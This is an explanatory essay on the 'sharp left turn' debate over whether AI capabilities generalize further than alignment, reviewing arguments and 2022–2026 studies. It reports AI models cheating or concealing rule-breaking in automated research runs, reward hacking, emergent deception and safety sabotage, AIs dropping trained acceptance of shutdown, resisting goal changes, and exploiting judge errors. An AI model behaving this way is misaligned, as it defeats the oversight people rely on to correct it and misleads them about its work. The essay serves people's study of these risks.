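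Pope's objection rules out a simple comparison between modern humans and a trained AI in a new environment, because humans inherit mostly a way of learning and a set of rewards. But the human case is still relevant if developers use the same training method and reward formula on a new model in a changed world, since the formula may no longer produce the behaviour they want. That failure would begin while the new model was being trained, not after an existing model had been released.

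### Ev comes back after 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he replaces evolution with an imaginary demigod called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives. For example, she makes pain unpleasant so that they avoid injury, and makes sweet food rewarding when they are hungry. After testing some humans in Africa and adjusting the design, she leaves them alone until 2025.

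| In the story | In AI development |
| --- | --- |
| Ev designs human drives and the human ability to learn | Programmers design an AGI's rewards and its learning method |
| A person learns during life | The AGI goes through training |
| An adult still learns new things | The trained AGI also goes on learning |
| Humans run their own affairs for 100,000 years | AGIs discover and do new things without detailed human approval |

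When Ev comes back, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky. Others take Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them, or Adderall to change how they pay attention. She gave people a taste for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but some now sit indoors and explore video game worlds. Many modern inventions satisfy the drives she gave people more directly than anything in the Africa she knew.

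The story avoids Sotala's main objection because Ev does have a target. Byrnes accepts Sotala's technical correction that fitness is relative, so Ev can't raise it for everyone at once. Instead, she wants each person to be close to the best they could do if nobody else changed.

The story also addresses part of Pope's objection, since it compares a person's learning during life with an AI's training and has a separate designer create the innate drives. But the people Ev finds when she returns are not the ones she tested, so Pope could still say that they had different training. The story therefore fits a succession of AIs that learn from one another better than it fits one AI with fixed parameters.

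Ev's story doesn't settle the dispute with Cannell and Grace, because she is fictional and readers can give her whatever preferences they like. Byrnes says that Ev might be pleased that humans are so numerous or horrified by their small families, and that she might or might not mind if they replaced their DNA. He claims only that she would be surprised, and that AGI programmers might be too. Some surprises could be welcome. Ev would presumably be delighted by vaccines, which save children's lives in a way she never planned.

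Developers may also be more careful than Ev. They could predict some problems, test their systems more thoroughly and supervise them while they work, whereas Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes thinks supervision is an especially important difference. He doubts that testing alone could give much confidence, because an AI that keeps learning will eventually have ideas and options that nobody thought to test.

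### Sweeteners, adoption and sperm donation

Modern life often separates what triggers a drive from what the drive used to achieve. Distinguishing the two makes the disagreement clearer.

An artificial sweetener tastes like sugar but provides almost none of its energy. People enjoy it even when they know this, so they evidently want the taste for its own sake. But sweeteners aren't a good example of people harming their own fitness, because someone with plenty of food may be healthier drinking diet cola than ordinary cola. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* gives a more troubling example. Our sense of taste evolved among people who sometimes nearly starved, and it now guides what we eat amid cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

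Parents who adopt an unrelated child may spend 20 years and a large part of their income on someone who won't pass on their family's genes. Soares can count this as evidence that people love children rather than genes. Adopting a relative's child is weaker evidence, because it can help the adopter's genes too. Sotala can reply that people evolved to care for children and still do. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ over whether the "goal" was the care or its usual genetic result. Similarly, an AI could keep the behaviour its developers rewarded and still fail to produce the result they hoped that behaviour would bring.

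Sperm donation is a good test of whether people want to spread their genes even without the usual rewards. A donor can have many genetic children without having to raise any of them. Byrnes says that if men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would bid their life savings to donate. Instead, some clinics pay donors. A few men have fathered hundreds of children this way, but most never try, although it would take little effort.

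Clinics often limit how many families can use one donor, and some men may not want unknown children to contact them later. These reasons could explain why a man who cared somewhat about spreading his genes wouldn't donate, but not why hardly anyone tries to buy a place as a donor. This evidence also avoids the main weakness of Soares's imaginary offers, because it concerns what people actually do.

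### Can one species provide a failure rate?

All three cases show that a drive that worked well in one environment can persist in another without serving its original purpose. They also show that people don't automatically adopt that purpose once they understand it. Someone can learn why sugar tastes good and still eat sweets for the taste. Developers therefore can't assume that an AI will adopt their goals just because it understands them.

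We can't use this evidence to estimate how often alignment will fail in AI. Suppose someone lists ten human drives and decides that seven still serve genetic fitness. The resulting 30 per cent failure rate depends on how she drew up the list, and would change if she counted the tastes for sugar, salt and fat as three drives instead of one. It also depends on whether she uses Cannell's measure, by which humans are a great success, or Soares's, by which nearly everyone fails. And all ten drives come from a single species, so they aren't ten independent trials.

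Evolution was also in a much worse position than developers are. Apes had no concept of fitness, so evolution couldn't have taught them to pursue it deliberately. That part of its failure was almost inevitable, and it is weak evidence about developers who can describe a goal in words to a model that already understands the words. Humans understood fitness only after selection had given them their drives, so their history doesn't show what happens when a system understands the intended goal while training is still shaping it.

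## Does alignment generalize less far than capability in AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on human evolution. An AI with false beliefs will keep running into evidence against them, because its predictions and plans will fail. An AI whose goals differ from what its developers wanted may get no such evidence of a problem, since its plans can still succeed. If so, abilities should carry over to new fields more reliably than alignment does.

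### Why the world corrects beliefs but not goals

In a passage from *AGI Ruin* that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, but not at a goal that fits the training objective on a range of test cases and departs from it outside that range.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives an example. Because of a quirk in its training data, a model has learned that the answer to a logarithm problem almost always starts with 2. It later uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the program works badly. The model looks for the mistake, finds the logarithm and recalculates it without the rule, even though nobody has told it that the rule is wrong.

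Suppose developers try to teach a model to be nice, but the people who grade its answers give slightly higher marks to flattery. The model ends up valuing both whatever seems nice and making people depend on it. It might notice this about itself, but whether it tries to change depends on what it already values. It could drop the flattery, drop the niceness or combine the two into something new, and none of these choices would cause an obvious failure, such as a program crashing.

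If a false belief causes a noticeable failure in 5 per cent of tasks, the chance that it goes unnoticed through 100 tasks is only about 0.6 per cent. But a wrong goal that never makes the AI's own plans fail could persist through any number of tasks.

The Goodfire essay also points out that badly designed training can still make a model more capable. If a team means to train a model on weather records but loads Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will still know more than before. A mistake in teaching values is more likely to cause failure, because only a narrow range of results would be what the developers wanted.

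An AI with exactly the values its developers wanted might even score worse in training than one without them. It might question whether solving ten million calculus problems in a row was worthwhile, or tell the graders something they didn't want to hear. Training would favour a model that didn't do these things. If the essay is right about this, alignment could fail before the AI meets any new situation.

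The argument is strongest for beliefs that an AI can check quickly. A false belief about economics or military strategy can last for decades, as many human ones have. People are also part of the world an AI acts in, so a bad goal does come under pressure as long as the AI has users who complain and developers who retrain it. The essay acknowledges this but argues that people have to design that pressure carefully, and that it disappears if they stop supervising the AI or lose control of its training.

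A more hopeful reply is that an AI might want to do what its developers want. Any mistake about their wishes would then be a false belief, which it could correct by asking them, as a new employee would. The essay argues that developers would first have to give the AI that desire, cleanly enough to outweigh its other desires. That still seems easier than teaching it every human value separately, since they would have to get only one goal right.

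### The goal that training leaves free

Soares thinks many kinds of training pull an AI towards the same good reasoning, the attractor well introduced earlier. He says this well has a "free parameter", the AI's goal. A navigation app finds routes in the same way whether its user is going to a hospital or to a bank he plans to rob. Better maps and faster calculation improve both routes without changing either destination. Soares sees no similarly strong pull towards the goals developers would choose.

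He also thinks that greater ability would weaken the restraints developers had trained into the AI. He compares them to a child's memorized error, such as 7 × 8 = 54, which she will drop once she understands multiplication because it conflicts with everything else she knows. A trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with almost any plan the AI might make, so Soares expects the AI to drop that too.

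The comparison with arithmetic seems too strong. An arithmetic error is false whatever the child wants, whereas a restraint conflicts only with the AI's other goals. An AI that valued the restraint for its own sake would have no contradiction to remove. Similarly, learning to pick locks doesn't by itself make a woman break her promise not to read her sister's diary.

Soares's argument is therefore strongest for restraints that are shallow habits and conflict with the AI's underlying goal. Some trained restraints may well be like that, since an AI that accepts shutdown out of habit gets the same reward as one that values human control.

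### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He started from a common way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers had remarked in passing that the reward model usually generalizes better than the chatbot. Millidge thinks this is true of judgement and action in general, for five reasons:

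- Reward models are often small additions to a much larger model, and they work well although developers have put little effort into them.
- A judge that is unsure can assume the worst and usually do fine. Someone who has to act needs to handle uncertainty much more precisely.
- Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and many results in computer science have the same form.
- People are much better at criticizing outcomes than at bringing them about.
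- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it.

Pope makes a similar case. Byrnes, summarizing it, says that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is against making one. People can therefore give an AI preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. Language models also learn about human values early, because people constantly discuss their values. A commenter on Byrnes's review notes that the training text presumably includes case law and millions of personal stories, along with other people's reactions to them.

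Experiments in mathematics give this some support. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained evaluators on the easier problems in a standard collection, levels 1 to 3, and found that these evaluators could usefully score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. But maths problems have right answers, and other work varies in how easily it can be judged. A person can judge a finished poem in a minute, whereas the effects of a new drug or a tax reform may take years to appear.

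Soares can accept nearly all of this. He already expects AIs to understand human values, but worries that they won't act on them. Millidge's argument still bears on that worry, because developers use judges to train models. If a judge stays reliable in fields where the AI has only just become capable, it can give low scores to plans that people would hate, a correction the AI wouldn't get from reality.

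The judge would have to withstand an AI that can search for the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000 will probably make no mistakes if it sees only a few plans, but an AI that tries 10,000 bad plans will find about ten that pass. Millidge acknowledges this weakness, especially when the AI trains directly against a much weaker judge, as he says current systems typically do. He also says he doesn't fully understand how developers would instil values in an AI.

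Ramana Kumar's 2022 summary of the debate, *Will capabilities generalise more*, includes a reply from a researcher who posts as TurnTrout. He argues that feedback shapes how an AI thinks without necessarily making it want high scores, so it may never look for mistakes in the scoring. That may be true, but if the AI happened to exploit such a mistake, training would still reinforce that behavior.

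### Would an aligned AI stay aligned?

In *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, Thane Ruthenis argues that an AI with a safe goal before the turn should keep it afterwards. Ruthenis agrees that many safety methods, including any based on human feedback, would break down at the turn. But an AI that understands its situation has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, because a changed AI would no longer pursue them.

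Ruthenis points out that human values survived our own leap in ability even though genetic fitness never became our goal. Commenters weren't so sure. One wouldn't want people from 500 years ago in charge of the galaxy, noting that they burned cats alive for entertainment. Another replied that people then and now wanted safety, happiness and prosperity, and mostly differed over how to achieve them. The writer of a later reply, apparently Ruthenis, no longer held the original claim quite as strongly.

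An AI could also keep its goal unchanged and still stop doing what people want, because it gains options that nobody considered when choosing the goal. For example, an AI that wants people to be healthy will have to decide what health means once it can rewrite their genes. Ruthenis calls this "goal translation" and lists it as an open problem, along with specifying a safe goal and getting that goal into the AI.

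Ruthenis thinks the turn could even help, because developers would have to align only a system roughly as intelligent as people, which would then protect its own goals. Otherwise, they would have to keep the AI's goals on track while training made it ever more intelligent. But an AI would protect a bad goal just as hard, so developers would have to get the goal right before the AI could defend it.

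Ruthenis doesn't think ordinary training would achieve this. It shapes an AI's behaviour in familiar situations, much as parents can force a child to behave without making her share their values. So despite the title of the post, Ruthenis agrees with Soares about what would happen by default. They seem to differ on how much of the problem would remain if somebody gave an AI a good goal.

### How much AIs learn without people

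Byrnes thinks the two sides are mostly imagining different kinds of AI. Pope and Millidge describe systems that people supervise. If such an AI finds a new way to do something, a person can look at it and say whether they like it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe systems that generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them for a long time with little human involvement. Each discovery gives such an AI new options and new ways of thinking about its situation. Experiments keep its beliefs accurate, but nothing similar keeps its goals aligned with what people want.

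Byrnes considers three reasons for optimism and doubts all of them:

- **People could stay involved at every step.** This is how most people used AI when he wrote, in January 2025, and he was happy about it. But he expects developers eventually to build AIs that don't need this help.
- **An AI's good motives could survive whatever it learns.** It might use its creativity only on the problem it was given, and never to find new ways of satisfying its own drives. Byrnes thinks this is neither safe by default nor doomed, and that it depends on how the AI works.
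- **Developers could build the right motive in directly.** They have tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings, which his imaginary designer Ev lacked. But the motive would have to withstand endless new ideas, and there is no precedent for that.

Byrnes also thinks that an AI following human preferences wouldn't be enough for a good future. For example, governments pay for research on dangerous viruses that he believes carries far more risk than benefit. An AI that talked them out of it would be using its own judgement, which it couldn't have got from the preferences that led to the research. One alternative is to give AIs social and moral drives like ours and accept whatever they come to want, as people do with the next generation. Overall, he leans towards pessimism, "although who knows".

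His account seems the most useful of the four because it turns an argument about the nature of goals into one about how much an AI learns between human checks, which people can measure. An agent that reports every hour to someone who understands its work is close to Millidge's picture, while one that works alone for a month in a field its supervisors don't understand is close to Soares's.

### What would count as a direct test?

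Researchers could test the hypothesis by training a model to behave well, then making it much more capable without rewarding any bad behaviour, and checking whether it still behaves well. If they reward bad behaviour, the model may behave worse, but that doesn't show that its capabilities generalized further than its alignment.

The goal misgeneralization experiments of 2021 and 2022 came fairly close to showing a sharp left turn. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent kept its skill at the game but ignored the coin, which nobody had rewarded it for doing. However, the researchers changed only the coin's position between training and testing, so the experiment didn't include the gain in capability that a sharp left turn involves.

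### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues write in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that models in this and later studies began to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. In one of the later studies, published in November 2025, Anthropic started from reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by cheating.

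In both cases, training taught the bad behaviour that then spread, so neither study tests the hypothesis directly. The Anthropic study is closer to something that could happen by accident, because developers often reward cheating without meaning to. It therefore supports the Goodfire essay's claim that training can teach something other than what its designers intended, but not the further claim that alignment fails because a model becomes more capable.

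The extra training may have made the models worse by damaging their abilities, since a model that has lost knowledge can give false answers without any intent to deceive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models trained on harmful examples with models that had comparable training on other examples. Larger losses of ability tended to go with larger changes in behaviour, but the models trained on harmful examples changed more than the comparison models, so lost ability alone doesn't explain the result. This also differs from the sharp left turn, in which ability goes up.

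Misbehaviour also seems to spread less to prompts further from the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures that distance by how differently the original model represents the prompts internally. In all 12 settings, models' answers were less "evil" on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This is reassuring about accidents in training, but less so if good behaviour fades in the same way, because the sharp left turn concerns fields very far from the training data.

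Researchers can't yet predict such effects well. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that the way models generalize has repeatedly surprised them, and that their forecasts rest on rules of thumb from earlier experiments. This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts from either side.

### Good behaviour can spread too

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads the way bad behaviour does. They wrote criteria for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations in 12 domains such as law, health and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances.

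The team trained two models with the same amount of computing power. One had only the usual training, while the other spent 5 per cent of its training on the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After the team corrected for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

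The more revealing experiment used only health conversations for that 5 per cent, and tested the model on other subjects. It did better than the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests. These are four of them, scored from 0 to 1:

| Test (a higher score is better) | Usual training | With health conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (could be chance) |
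| Not deceiving people in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |

It's hard to see how advice about medicine would teach a model specific rules against cheating at programming, so the result suggests that training can strengthen a general tendency to behave well. That counts against the idea that alignment training always stays shallow. However, 0.400 is a low score, and OpenAI was testing its own method.

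The improvements were also harder to undo. When the team told the ordinary model to act as a bad source of medical advice, its average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The model with the extra training across all the domains lost less, and it also held up better after the team trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers.

This isn't a direct test of the sharp left turn either. Training taught the good behaviour, and the team compared models with similar training rather than one model before and after a large gain in ability. Soares would also expect good results at this stage, but he needs to explain why a tendency that spread from medicine to programming would fail to spread further.

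### Do more capable models behave better?

Another approach is to compare existing models. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on their traits rose from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and then to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Each model was more capable than the one before, so capability and measured alignment rose together. But because OpenAI also changed its safety training between models, the trend can't show what would have happened if only capability had improved. Recent models were still relatively weak on corrigibility, one of the properties Soares expects to fail.

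The team also compared scores on a large set of alignment tests across OpenAI's models. A model that did well on one test was only slightly more likely to do well on another, with an average correlation of about 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, but weak enough that it is risky to assume an honest model won't cheat.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) reports a more consistent pattern among 14 models. (A POMDP is a mathematical description of acting with incomplete information.) The paper ranked the models by alignment on shopping, professional work and computer tasks, and the rankings agreed fairly well. About 39 per cent of the variation in alignment on the professional and computer tasks was unrelated to capability. Most of the rest presumably was related, so more capable models tended to be better aligned, but a buyer couldn't judge a model's alignment from its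 capability alone.

These comparisons test the hypothesis more directly than the emergent misalignment studies do, because the models differ in capability. So far the results mostly support Millidge and Pope. Their weakness is that all the models predate any sharp left turn, and both sides expect alignment scores to improve during that period.

### Failing like a hot mess

A badly aligned AI may consistently pursue a wrong goal, or it may fail in a different way each time, which the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein calls being a "hot mess". *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of failure becomes more common as models become more capable.

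They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An archer whose arrows all land in the same spot to the left of the target has high bias, and one whose arrows scatter widely has high variance. The team defined error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes follow no pattern.

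They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were more erratic than its shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain the pattern. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

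The effect of ability was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

A model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, with 20 from bias and 20 from variance, while a larger one has an error of 10, with 2 from bias and 8 from variance. Incoherence, the share due to variance, is 50 per cent in the small model and 80 per cent in the larger one, even though the larger model has less bias and less variance.

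The team also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers think the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. That is roughly the reverse of what Soares predicts. But every training example showed the right objective, so nothing in the training pushed the networks towards a different one.

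Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to persistently pursue a wrong goal. In their comparison of model sizes, capability rose without any training in bad behaviour. But they mostly measured whether models gave correct answers, and they didn't test whether a trained goal carried over to a new field. They also believe the training objectives for their tasks were sound. They worry that where developers have specified the objective badly, errors from that objective would come to dominate as models became more capable, because other kinds of error would shrink.

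Incoherence also offers less protection as AIs improve at long tasks. An AI too erratic to finish a month-long project couldn't carry out a month-long plan to escape human control either, but developers have strong reasons to remove that weakness. When the team averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers would leave about a thirty-second of the variance. Averaging is harder when an AI acts in the real world, because it usually can't undo its actions, but other ways of correcting errors might work there.

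### Can AIs repair alignment failures?

If alignment doesn't keep up by itself, AIs might help people improve it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher. The test covered ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round a model's safety training. Two of the paper's three authors were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

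Five copies worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the small model on three to five sets of questions. It measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has covered half the distance to 1.0. The program combined the results so that a method scored zero overall if scores on even one set of questions did not improve. It also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

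For all ten problems, the leading method improved the small model's results on questions Claude had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude had to work on several sets of questions at once, because methods it developed on a single set didn't generalize.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. Claude's best method did better than the researchers' ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

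In the main experiment, Claude changed the small models' behaviour while largely preserving their abilities, so the study doesn't test whether alignment survives a gain in ability. It is relevant to the DeepMind team's second claim, that methods which worked on earlier systems will fail on more capable ones. The methods also worked on larger models, but a model 4.7 times larger is a modest step compared with the change Soares has in mind.

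The study is also a partial answer to Byrnes, who calls it a "chicken-and-egg error" to expect AIs to do alignment research before they are capable enough to be dangerous. Claude did useful research, but people had already chosen the problems and the tests. It is much harder to choose them beforehand when deciding whether a new kind of AI is safe, because nobody knows in advance which questions to ask.

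Even with fixed tests, Claude didn't always follow the rules. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent, or about 38, in which they detected cheating. Some copies resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and some concealed rule-breaking, such as using test data.

The team could catch this because they knew what cheating would look like. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a harder case, in which AIs doing alignment research aren't trying to deceive anyone but make systematic mistakes on questions that people can't easily check. Their work could convince people and other AIs and still be wrong. Developers would then build the next system wrongly believing they had aligned it.

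## Could people notice the change and stop it?

A failure of alignment would do much less harm if people saw it early and could still stop the system. The DeepMind team's third claim is that people can't do this, either because the change happens too fast for anyone to notice or because they notice but can't fix the problem in time. People are more likely to miss the change if AI abilities appear suddenly, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether they do.

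### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and larger versions did much better. On a test of 57 subjects, including history and law, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did far better.

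Such gains can badly mislead forecasters. In one of their examples, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of what words mean in context. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, apparently because it was about three times as large.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit number, and that it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It will get the whole number right with probability p⁵. The last column of this table extends the same reasoning to a project with 50 steps that must all succeed:

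| Chance of getting each digit or step right | Average number of wrong digits out of five | Chance that all five digits are right | Chance that all 50 steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

A researcher who counts wrong digits will see steady progress in the second column, but one who gives credit only for finished projects will see almost no progress until p passes 90 per cent, followed by a sharp rise.

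Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, the same answers showed smooth improvement. They also wrote more test questions and found that the smaller models' accuracy was low but above chance. A short test can easily miss such low accuracy, since a model that solves one problem in 200 has about a 61 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 problems. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

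Wei and his colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but they considered this explanation incomplete. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points to a task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. The performance curve bends sharply even under the smooth measure that developers use in training. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer's team hadn't explained how to predict which measures will jump or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable.

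For safety, the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters. A burglar who can open only nine of the ten locks between him and a safe gets nothing, but one more lesson could get him into it. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* makes a similar point about persuasion and biological research, where an AI could quickly go from succeeding occasionally to succeeding reliably. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is still good news for anyone trying to give a warning, because it means someone measuring the right thing could often have seen the gain coming.

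Some jumps do seem to happen inside the models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied small language models of five sizes, each trained from ten random starting points. Earlier work had found that models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on the starting point, and that larger models succeed more often. The paper found that an ability can appear abruptly during training, when the model learns which earlier words to attend to.

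If two runs in ten succeed at one size, five at the next and eight at the one after, the average success rate rises smoothly from 20 to 80 per cent, even though no single run improved gradually. A company that trains only one model at its largest size can't calculate that average. These models were tiny, however, with at most 410 million parameters.

Researchers still dispute whether abilities emerge suddenly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026). Both sides could accept the point made in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that developers can predict quite well how a larger model's overall training loss will fall, but are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do.

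### A steady index and a sudden score

Two measurements from 2026 show the same contrast in the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score described earlier. The highest score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, the last set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate, and Epoch's September 2026 data insight puts it at 14. Anyone who watched only this index would have seen progress speed up once and then continue steadily.

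ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September under the conditions the foundation uses to compare models. At its usual rate, Epoch's index would have gained about 7 points over those six months.

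A smooth average can hide many jumps like this. Suppose that AI goes from useless to perfect at a different one of 60 skills each month. The average will rise by about 1.7 percentage points every month for five years, even though AI learned each skill in a single month. Epoch's index is more complicated than an average, but it could be smooth for the same reason. Steady progress on the index is therefore good evidence against a leap in every field at once, which the strong version of the sharp left turn requires, but weak evidence against a leap in one dangerous field.

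ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show a leap in a dangerous field either. It tests puzzle-solving, AI companies presumably worked hard on it once it existed, and the July score shows that the gain took months.

A second result from September may be more worrying. On the day Astra scored 62.7 per cent, the foundation also ran it with OpenAI's features for managing the information a model works with, and it scored 99.9 per cent. Nobody retrained the model between the two tests. The DeepMind team had suggested that a change in a model's situation could bring out abilities it already had, and a tester who used only the standard set-up would have badly underestimated what Astra could do.

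Tests can also become too easy to give any warning. METR measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before an AI fails at it half the time. In May 2026 it said its results above 16 hours were unreliable because its current tasks weren't hard enough. A jump from 20 hours to 200 might not show up clearly.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains Yudkowsky's position with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The jump from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the jump from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Historians may later find a measure on which both years look the same, but that won't help people living through the second. The slow takeoff that Christiano expects would give governments and companies time to respond, but he still put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

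### Can anyone see a turn coming?

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda proposed a way to get earlier warning. They looked at seven BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy had risen sharply at a certain model size. The probability that models assigned to the correct answer had risen smoothly with size, even among models that almost never got it right. Perez and Nanda suggested measuring the probability of deception, power-seeking and situational awareness in the same way.

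For example, a model might have one chance in a million of lying to its supervisor in a given test, its successor one in 100,000, and the next model one in 10,000. People would probably not see a lie in ordinary use, but the trend would be clear. The company could then try remedies before lying became common. Perez and Nanda later clarified that they hoped to predict whether a dangerous behaviour would appear, rather than exactly when.

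Commenters found several weaknesses. One asked at what point on the smooth line the jump should happen. Tasks on which models never improved might have smooth lines too, and then the line would be little help in predicting which abilities were coming. Another pointed out that models get better at producing coherent text of every kind, so a tester would have to compare the rise in lying with any rise in honest replies. If the probability of an honest reply is also rising tenfold with each model, the rise in lying may mean nothing.

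The result also depends on how the tester prompts the model. On the BIG-Bench task Web of Lies, PaLM models of every size got about half the answers right, as if they were guessing. When researchers prompted the same models to reason step by step, scores rose with model size from about 45 per cent to nearly 100.

A third objection is that nobody would know what to measure. Someone testing whether chimps were about to become a technological species could estimate how likely a chimp is to come up with algebra. That estimate would have been practically zero until shortly before our ancestors started on the path that led to algebra. Nanda himself expected abrupt changes inside networks to matter a great deal, because he had studied some in small networks.

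The method seems useful for behaviour that people have already thought of and can prompt a model to show. One commenter proposed a fair test in which researchers would look only at small models' results, predict how larger models did on the same tasks, and then check their predictions. If the method couldn't predict jumps in arithmetic ability, it would deserve little trust for predicting deception.

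### Why the timing of the first turn matters

Adam Jermyn argues in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* that the outcome depends heavily on how capable AI is when the turn happens. If AI is still weak, people will see models that looked aligned go wrong, and can study why without much danger. If AI is already far better than humans at research and has stayed aligned until then, it will have helped people solve much of the problem. Jermyn thinks the worst time is near human level, when AI is too dangerous to experiment on and not yet much help.

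He adds that an AI might become dangerous before it could do any original science, for instance by competently carrying out a plan based on publicly available information. At the turn, the AI could then be too dangerous to experiment on safely but not yet able to give superhuman help with alignment.

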